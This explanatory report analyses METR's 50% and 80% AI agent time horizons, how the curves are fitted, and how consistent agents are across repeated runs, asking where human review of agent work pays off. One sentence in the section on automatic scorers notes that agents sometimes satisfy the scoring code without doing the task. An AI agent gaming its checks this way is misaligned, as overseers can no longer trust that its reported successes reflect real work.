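# The gap between 50% and high-reliability AI time horizons, and where human review still pays

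## What are the 50% and 80% horizons, and why might human review belong between them?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same task. The 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025, and people now often cite its chart of rising horizons when they argue about the speed of AI progress.

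Those arguments are mostly about how fast the horizons are growing. The gap between the two horizons matters for a more practical question, which is who checks the work. An agent that gets a one-hour job right 70% of the time is of little use to someone who needs the job right, unless somebody can identify the failures. So the tasks between the horizons look like a natural place for human review.

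### How METR builds a horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, and the hardest take a working day or more. Each task has written instructions and code that scores the result. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, in a suite that now holds 228. A further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT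 Technology Review.

One task from the middle of the original suite, munge_data, is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. Whoever does the task has to infer the conversion rules from examples. METR rates it at 56 minutes.

To get a figure like that, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the task under a timer, with roughly the instructions and tools that the agent will have. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people finished munge_data in 40, 56 and 78 minutes (invented numbers). The geometric mean is 56. METR uses this kind of average because some people take much longer than others and it does not want one slow attempt to dominate the estimate, as METR researcher David Rein explained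 on the podcast AXRP (episode *47*). For the 29% of tasks in the current suite that lack usable human times, METR relies on an expert's value instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

Next the agent attempts the task alone, typically six to eight times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If the scoring code returns a grade, METR sets a passing threshold that represents human performance. If four out of six runs pass, the task adds one point to a graph, at 56 minutes and a 67% success rate.

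The other tasks contribute their own points, and METR fits a logistic curve through them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With t for the human time of a task, the predicted success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for reading off any other horizon, and for 80% it comes to

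80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon, h, of two hours and a slope, β, of 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, and the curve predicts 68% success on munge_data. If β were 2 instead, the 80% horizon would be an hour and the predicted success on munge_data would be 82%. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on the slope, and two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ considerably in their reliability on shorter tasks.

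Both horizons are read off a fitted curve, so they depend on the choice of curve. A logistic curve with a normal slope predicts almost no failures on trivial tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon, so some of the gap between them may be an artefact. Nguyen and Fithian object to the separate assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In their reanalysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a modest gain in ability would produce a large jump in measured horizon for an agent in that range.

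### What a horizon does not measure

An agent's running time does not enter into the calculation of its time horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among a thousand workers. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones.

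The tasks are also tidy and come from a few technical fields, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate a working day or a given share of jobs. METR expects horizons to vary greatly from one field to another. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real research work.

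The horizons also depend on whose time is measured. METR's paid testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave some contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractor 81. For METR's purposes, that issue is closer to an 81-minute task than a 5-minute one, and the difference will matter a great deal when the maintainer is the reviewer.

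People working alone don't always succeed either. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to their human testers, the testers' 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

### Three ways to use the same agent

Suppose a company needs the file conversion from munge_data for its nightly data processing. It could let the agent write the script and put it straight into service. Such an agent is unreviewed, meaning its work takes effect without a person checking it. Someone may look through the logs a week later, but by then any bad data has already spread.

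Or the agent could finish the script and hand it to an engineer, who reads it, tries it on a sample, and then accepts it, sends it back or repairs it. In this human-reviewed design, the agent still does the whole job alone. The engineer reviews the script once, at the end, and can stop it from being used.

The company could also have the engineer use the model as an assistant. She asks for a function that reads the first file type, checks it, corrects a misunderstanding, and asks for the next piece, until the job is done. She holds the plan, so the model gets only requests that might each take a person five minutes, never the whole 56-minute task. The imaginary agent with the two-hour horizon would succeed at about 96% of tasks that short. But the engineer is there throughout, so she saves time only through faster typing and lookup. How much time she saves depends rather little on either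 horizon.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, while people remained central to the work. TechRadar's article on the same findings, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, notes that assignments that look finished can still contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Human review seems well suited to roughly this situation, where agents succeed about half the time and people correct their work.

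### The hypothesis

In this report, "the band" means the tasks that are longer than an agent's 80% horizon but shorter than its 50% horizon. The hypothesis is that human-reviewed designs belong only in the band.

The imaginary agent shows why someone might think review belongs between the two horizons. On five-minute jobs it fails about one time in twenty-five, so about twenty-four of every twenty-five reviews would change nothing. On eight-hour jobs it succeeds one time in five, so the reviewer would reject most of the work and a person would have to do those jobs anyway. Jobs like munge_data fall between the horizons, and the agent gets 68 out of a hundred right. A reviewer who catches and fixes nine in ten of the 32 faulty scripts lets about three through. The customer then gets a working script about 97% of the time, and if reading a script takes much less time than writing one, the service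 still costs less than an engineer.

METR finds very similar growth trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. If both keep growing at the same rate, the band between them will move to longer tasks without closing, and reviewers will move with it. Human review would then be a lasting part of how people use agents, applied to tasks a little longer than those the agents can do reliably.

The review range is the set of tasks on which an agent with a reviewer costs less than both an unreviewed agent and a person working alone. It may not match the band between the 50% and 80% horizons, because the band depends only on success rates, while the review range also depends on the cost of a check, the cost of the person's time and the damage done by undetected faults. Neither threshold was derived from these factors. The 50% threshold is the midpoint of a logistic curve, and 80% is a stricter rate that METR's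 data can still support. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

Review could therefore be worthwhile on either side of the band between the two horizons. A change to a payment system might deserve review even if the agent gets such changes right 98% of the time, because one bad change could cost more than reviewing a thousand. A bug may take a day to find but two minutes to confirm, so a 20% success rate might be good enough, since the reviewer loses almost no time on the failures. Inside the band, a rough summary that few people rely on may not be worth checking. METR's tasks cannot settle such cases because very few of them penalize a single mistake, and whether review is worth paying for depends largely on what a mistake would cost.

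The hypothesis holds only if the gap between the horizons is real, reviewers catch errors cheaply, and no automated check can do the same job for less.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is meaningful in practice only if success in actual work falls gradually as jobs get longer, and length is a usable guide to which jobs will go wrong. If an agent's failures depend on something else, such as unfamiliar software or vague instructions, a manager who chooses jobs for review by their length will choose many of the wrong ones.

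Whether review saves time depends on the reviewer as well as the work. The obvious person to check a change to a codebase is its maintainer, but on the METR issue above, the maintainer could do the whole job in five minutes. Reviewing an agent's attempt would have to take her less than that to be worthwhile. The same task takes a contractor 81 minutes, so there is much more labour to save. I suspect much of the disagreement about whether review is worthwhile comes from some people picturing the maintainer and others the contractor.

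The condition about machine checks is awkward because every task in METR's 228-task suite has an automatic scorer, so the standard evidence for the band comes from tasks that a machine can already check. Those tasks still need people, because someone has to write the scorer, which may take knowing the answer, and agents sometimes satisfy the scoring code without doing the task. METR has several people examine the runs that its software and staff flag for this. Work that no program can score, such as designing new evaluations, needs a human reviewer, but so far models have produced little of it worth reviewing. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and the METR researchers who judged the results found none of them useful.

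## How wide is the gap on benchmarks?

According to published figures, a leading agent's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is between a quarter and a tenth of its 50% horizon. The table gives both horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The ratio is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, and β is the slope of the logistic curve that passes through both.

| Agent | METR task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β |
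|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min (reported) | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | expanded (January 2026) | about 12 h | about 70 min (reported) | about 10 | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | expanded (January 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 to 4 h | at least 4 | at most 1 |

For Opus 4.6, the gap between the high-reliability and 50% horizons runs from a little over an hour of skilled work to a day and a half. A large share of the jobs a manager might give a junior engineer falls in that gap.

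Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. METR gives the 50% horizon for GPT-5, and Lee reports the one for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both figures for Opus 4.5. The 80% figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are second-hand. For Mythos Preview, Naam puts the 80% horizon on METR's chart at 4 hours, while another published figure is 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon is only a lower limit, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The true ratio for Mythos could be four, or ten like the others.

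Horizon estimates also vary with the task suite. Lee gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 3 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. According to METR, the new estimates generally lie within the confidence intervals of the old ones, but those intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

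The fitting procedure also affects the size of the gap. METR first published horizons of 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes for Opus 4.6, a ratio of nearly 14. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that pulls the fitted parameters towards zero. Pulling the slope towards zero flattens the curve and widens the gap. The later figures for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of about 10.

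### How the slope fixes the ratio

On METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, where β is the curve's slope. A tenfold gap between the two horizons therefore requires a slope of log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6.

A 50% success rate is odds of one to one, and 80% is odds of four to one, so the odds double twice between the two horizons. With a slope of 1, halving the length of the task doubles the odds, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the task has to be about 3.2 times shorter to double the odds, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

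A different model of failure predicts a much narrower gap. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task (counted in human time), much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The success rate then halves each time the task grows by h:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The success rate under this formula reaches 80% when t is 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon is about one third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but the reported 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes.

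The gap on METR's tasks is therefore about three times as wide as a constant failure rate would make it. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. If an agent always fails some half-hour tasks and always solves some ten-hour tasks, its average success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer.

The two curves are hard to tell apart by how well they fit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to AI attempts at Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats METR's logistic curve as a convenient form and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning degrades as problems get harder. That seems right to me for the 50% horizon, where the choice of curve matters least. The choice matters more at 80%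 and much more at 99%.

### Why the 80% figure is weak

METR included the 80% horizon mainly as a check on the 50% result. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, to fit an agent's results on both one-minute and ten-hour tasks, so a change in the results at one end also moves the curve at the other.

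An agent's 80% horizon can fall even when the agent has not become worse at anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent passes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, with equally many runs at each length. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 fits these results perfectly, and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If a new version passes 50% of the eight-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others, the fitted curve flattens. The 50% horizon rises from two hours to about five, which is reasonable, but the 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to about 16, even though the new version still passes 80% of half-hour tasks.

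Kwa warns of this effect in his note, and something like it may have happened with Opus 4.5. On the same suite, its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 is mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but an agent could also produce this pair of horizons by improving a little on half-hour tasks and a lot on long ones, or by failing a few trivial tasks. An agent's raw success rate on half-hour tasks is a better guide to its reliability on them than either horizon.

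Kwa would have preferred a spline, a flexible curve made of several joined pieces, which can follow the short and long tasks separately. But METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Reproducing its results also takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the confidence intervals, and each fit would take longer with a more complicated curve.

Nguyen and Fithian worked around the shortage of tasks by pooling the 26 AIs in METR's data. Their baseline gives every AI the same slope and lets only the 50% horizon vary, an approach METR had also tried. To compare it with METR's separate slopes, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the held-back results. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

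If all agents have the same slope, they all have the same ratio between their horizons, and the differences among the table's ratios of five, ten and eleven are mostly noise. METR's figures therefore aren't good evidence that GPT-5 had a narrower gap than Opus 4.5.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline shared by all the AIs. In a second version, they also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. This version uses item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Both versions beat the shared-slope baseline on all 12 measures, including those for the 80% horizon, but most of the margins for individual AIs are too small to be certain of.

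Success hardly changes with task length in the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small difference in success rate can change the 80% horizon by many minutes. The reported 80% horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, 25 and 27 minutes, lie just inside the upper end of that stretch. An agent that passes 82% of half-hour tasks has an 80% horizon above 30 minutes, while one that passes 78% might have a horizon of only a few minutes, even though employers would notice little difference between the two.

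For the strongest AIs, however, the new curves are nearly the same as the old ones. The refit changes the curves most for AIs with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. So it gives reasons to distrust a precise 80% horizon, but its estimates for recent agents are not very different from the old ones.

### A narrower estimate from other benchmarks

*BRIDGE* (2026) found that the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. That ratio of about three is close to what a constant failure rate would give. Liu, Gala and colleagues combined METR's original tasks with four other benchmarks and estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it. They then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes, with each additional unit of difficulty corresponding to about 2.26 times as much human work.

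The 80% horizon varied with the kind of work:

| Benchmark | Tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | machine-learning competitions | 1.1 h |
| METR | mostly software and AI research | 54 min |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software issues from GitHub | 44 min |
| GDPval | professional work from 44 occupations | 20 min |

Success rates also fell more gradually with task length on GDPval than on METR's tasks. That may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues scored the work. GDPval has no automatic scorer, so they had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, grade each task from one to five and counted a four as a success.

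I don't think a ratio of three contradicts METR's ratio of ten, because the two methods measure task length differently. METR plots success against the time people took, while Liu and colleagues plot it against a time they infer from how hard models found the task. If a task takes a person three hours but most models solve it, their method will tend to count it as short. This removes much of the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length, and that variation flattens METR's curve.

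They also simplified METR's repeated runs by counting a task as solved if the model passed at least half of its attempts, and as failed otherwise. Six successes in ten attempts, for example, counted as a success. This too should make the fall from success to failure look sharper.

METR's wider gap is probably more relevant to a manager deciding which jobs to send to a reviewer. She can estimate how long a job would take a person, but she usually can't know in advance how hard it will be for models. If she could, that would be a better guide than length to which jobs need review.

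### Reliability above 80%

An 80% success rate is still poor for most purposes. Kwa notes that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Nobody has measured a time horizon at that success rate.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a tester needs roughly that many successes without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. METR's whole expanded suite has fewer than 300 tasks across all lengths. Running the same few tasks hundreds of times would not solve the problem, because they might not include the type of task that the agent fails in actual use.

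The scoring would have to be almost perfect as well. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a flawless agent scores 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero. Kwa wants such errors on far fewer than 1% of tasks. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

Reading the 99% horizon off the existing curve is no substitute for measuring it. The next table shows two sets of estimates for the other horizons of an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Opus 4.6. One set uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, and the other assumes a constant failure rate.

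| Success rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 1 h 11 min | 3 h 52 min |
| 95% | 5 min | 53 min |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 min |

The two columns differ by a factor of three at 80% reliability and a factor of thirty at 99%. If the logistic column is right, someone who needs 99% reliability could hand over hardly any work without review, whereas the other column would let them hand over many small chores. METR's data are not enough to determine which column is right at 99%.

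METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, mainly extends the measurements to much longer tasks. METR had last extended its chart in May, with Mythos Preview. The new tasks should help measure the 50% horizons of agents that are too capable for the earlier suite, but measuring a 99% horizon requires many short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also caution that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond the present range. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply, and either would change the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons.

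The update also tests judgement. Models had to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they scored the arguments less well than humans did. Even an 80% horizon seems hard to establish for such work, let alone a 99% one, when competent people disagree about the right answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited in the article, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended ones.

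### Marcus's objection

When METR published its result for Mythos Preview, some commentators worried that the model had exceeded what METR's chart could measure, since it could do nearly all the tasks METR had prepared. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at the arbitrary 50% success level. METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape but much lower values, so the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. Marcus considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI and argues that a chart based on 50% success does not address it at all.

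METR answers the general objection by saying that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate, and it expects the true horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

This is good evidence against the view that agents are improving only at succeeding occasionally. It also makes Marcus's "at all" too strong, because it means a 50% horizon is a rough guide to the 80% one. The success of Nguyen and Fithian's shared slope supports that. But however fast horizons are growing, someone who needs Opus 4.6 to succeed four times in five still has to keep to jobs of around an hour.

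Marcus's argument is stronger at 95% or 99%. With a logistic curve and a shared slope, every horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so similar trends at 99% follow from the choice of curve. Real agents might not fit that curve. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks because it misreads its instructions, whether the tasks take a minute or a day. Its 50% and 80% horizons would hardly be affected and could keep doubling for years, while its 99% horizon stayed at zero.

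METR's figures do not show whether agents have a floor of this kind. If they do, short, routine jobs well below the band will still need review when one failure in fifty is too many, even as horizons grow longer.

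## Does an agent fail on certain tasks or on certain runs?

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can behave very differently. An erratic agent has an even chance of success each time it tries any task, while a consistent agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. If each makes four attempts at a task picked at random, the erratic agent succeeds all four times in about 6% of cases (0.5^4) and the consistent agent in 50%.

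If one success in four attempts is enough, the erratic agent succeeds 94% of the time and the consistent agent 50%, because retrying a task doesn't change the consistent agent's result.

Researchers write pass^k for the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, and pass@k for the probability that at least one does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate each from a limited number of runs, which is to calculate the share of all groups of k runs that meet the condition. If an agent passes four of its six runs at munge_data, the file-conversion task, those runs make 15 pairs. Six pairs contain two successes and 14 contain at least one, so pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%, and pass@2 is 14/15, or 93%. The calculation assumes that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged, which is false if the agent overwrites the source files on its first attempt.

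### Evidence from repeated runs

Real agents fall between these extremes, and on METR's tasks they are closer to the consistent one, where an agent gets the same result every time it tries a task. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, and METR runs the agent six times on each. If GPT-5 had an even chance of solving each task on every run, about 3% of the tasks would have produced six identical results, but about two-thirds did.

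"Always" here means in all six runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task passes six runs in a row more than half the time, so in daily use GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it always solved.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all the AIs and tasks in METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous. Their baseline curve gives every task of the same length the same chance of success and treats runs as independent. It predicts that about 60% of the sets would be unanimous, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. The other 23 percentage points must come from tasks that are easier or harder than their length suggests, or from something else that makes runs of the same task turn out alike.

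An October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, as summarized in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), compares the usual 50% horizon with the four-run horizon, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, the four-run horizon is 2.33 times shorter in METR's original data and 2.39 times shorter in the expanded data. The two horizons would be equal if agents were perfectly consistent. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the four-run horizon would be 8 to 16 times shorter, given slopes of 0.8 to 0.6 on METR's curve.

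Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so the average ratio puts its four-run horizon at about 5 hours, even though its 80% horizon is only 70 minutes. The curve predicts that 63% of single attempts at five-hour tasks succeed. If those tasks were all equally hard, four attempts in a row would succeed only 16% of the time. The four-run horizon implies a rate of 50% instead, which means that the agent does roughly half of the five-hour tasks dependably and repeatedly fails most of the others. The tasks between its 80% and 50% horizons would then include many that hardly need a reviewer, mixed with many that the agent cannot do.

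### How much difficulty varies at a given length

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much more a manager could delegate if she knew a job's difficulty for the agent as well as its length. Moss fitted an item-response model in which tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, then calculated the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a random task of that length. Unusually hard tasks lower the success rate in the second case.

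The 80% horizons under the two answers differ by about a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. For a stronger agent, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, it is about 110 minutes and 5 minutes.

Moss took this to mean that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, but people who work on METR's estimates disagreed in the comments. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already reflects the mixture. METR's own figure for the stronger agent was 42 minutes. Moss accepted that describing METR's method as one for tasks of average difficulty had been wrong.

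The size of the gap is also in doubt. A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for random tasks were about twice as long as METR's. That model calculated horizons using only tasks that people had completed. Moss included tasks whose human times were estimates, and a bad estimate can make a task look unusually easy or hard. So a factor of ten may be too high, though the unanimous runs are good evidence that tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

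### Benchmarks where the run matters more

Results on other benchmarks are less clear-cut. *ORAgentBench* (2026) sets problems in operations research, such as scheduling and allocation, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sets multi-stage analytical tasks. The table shows some of their results beside METR's for GPT-5.

| Tasks | Agent | Attempts at each | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
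| Software, 90 min to 3 h | GPT-5 | 6 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Operations research, easy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 56% | 22% |
| Operations research, medium | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 44% | 15% |
| Operations research, hard | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 32% | 3% |
| Staged analysis, "go" tier | GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 54% | 31% |
| Staged analysis, "divert" tier | GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of the 107 operations-research problems at least once, but only 14 on all three attempts. GPT-5 was more consistent on METR's tasks. Of those it solved at least once, it solved half every time, even with twice as many attempts. On the hard operations-research problems, DeepSeek solved 11 at least once but only one every time, so a single success there is very weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

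The same agent can also fail in both ways. GLM-5.3-Flash made 54 attempts at the 18 tasks in the "divert" tier and got none right, so more attempts seem pointless there. In the "go" tier, its results varied between attempts on 11 of the 48 tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* reports that in a third tier, "stop", GPT-6 Astra solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

An older result, cited in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), shows that the two causes can both contribute to an agent's failures. On τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% eight times in a row. The second figure would have been 61% if GPT-4o had always passed or always failed a given task, and 2% if it had had the same chance of success on every task. In their own study of ten open models and more than 23,000 runs, Khanal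 and colleagues also found that single-attempt success rates predicted repeated success poorly.

### Whether the risk changes during a task

The philosopher Toby Ord first explained METR's results mainly by what happens during a run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant failure rate for each minute a human would take to do the task. One reason to expect this is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps.

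In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute the further it gets into a task. He based this on a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if the parameter is 1 and falls over time if it is lower. The agents' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. Ord was less sure about very high reliability. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long, and he did not think the data could settle which curve was right.

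A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's risk of failure per minute appear to fall as it works. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of ten minutes. Within each kind, the risk per minute is constant. The agent passes 74% of all ten-minute tasks, and a single constant risk for the whole collection would then imply 17% success on one-hour tasks. The actual rate is 47%, because the hard tasks account for nearly all the failures and the easy ones keep the average up.

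Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. Zhao proved in November 2026 that it rules out any firm conclusion from the horizon curve alone. Falling, constant and rising risk within tasks can all produce exactly the same curve when the slope of METR's logistic curve is below 1, as it is for most of the agents considered so far. More data of the same kind would therefore not distinguish between them.

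Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases, under certain assumptions. Zhao's main formula, with the letters changed to match pass^k, is

P_k(t) = P_1(k^(1/a) × t)

Here P_1(t) is the success rate of single attempts at tasks of length t, and P_k(t) is the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. The number a is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant during a task, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls.

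If the risk of failure per hour is constant, an agent is as likely to fail at least once in two attempts at a one-hour task as it is to fail one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the formula matches one hour with two. If the risk rises as a task goes on, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single task shorter than two hours carries the same risk as two one-hour attempts.

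Under the formula, the four-run horizon is the single-run horizon divided by 4^(1/a). This factor is 4 if risk is constant (a = 1) and about 10 if a is 0.6. Merlet Echavarría's factor of 2.3 to 2.4 corresponds to an a of about 1.6, which suggests rising risk rather than either of Ord's readings.

Zhao's own analysis of METR's runs supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. No model showed clear evidence of falling risk. In METR's original data, the five strongest models all had 95% intervals that indicated rising risk. In the expanded data, only three of the five models that could be tested the same way did. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under a timer, none of the ten strongest models in the expanded data gave a clear result.

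The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent once its difficulty is accounted for. An infrastructure fault that spoils several runs launched together would make their results agree, and that agreement would look like rising risk. Zhao guarded against this by pairing runs from different batches, but pairing cannot remove a problem that affects every batch. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and its finding on whether the risk rises or falls depends on the logistic curve being right. METR's data cannot confirm these assumptions.

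Calling the result a risk "within" a task also assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours. If it does, risk probably rises because small mistakes accumulate. Otherwise, long tasks may be harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests. To find out, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, many times each.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this one. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As tasks grew, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, came to dominate. This is consistent with risk that rises during a task, since an agent has more to forget later on. But a change in the mix of failures doesn't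 measure the risk at each step, and joining independent tasks makes a job broader as well as longer.

Whether the risk of failure rises during a run would affect when a reviewer should check the work. If it rises, she could split a long job and check each part before the next begins, so that the agent never reaches the stage where failure is more likely. If the risk is constant, an early check would mainly keep the agent from building more work on a mistake.

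### Sorting jobs or repeating them

GPT-5's results suggest how much each approach could achieve. In an illustrative set of 90 jobs, each about two hours long, it always gets 30 right, never gets another 30 right, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 30. One attempt at each job would produce about 45 successes. Unlimited attempts, with a perfect way of picking the successful ones, would produce 60. The 30 jobs it never gets right would still need a person.

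A manager who could tell the three groups apart would do better than one who reviews everything. She could assign the impossible jobs to a person from the start, leave the safe ones unreviewed, and have a reviewer check 30 jobs instead of 90. Nobody would spend an hour diagnosing a failure on a job the agent couldn't do. When an agent is as consistent as GPT-5 is here, much of the value of human judgement comes from deciding which jobs to give it.

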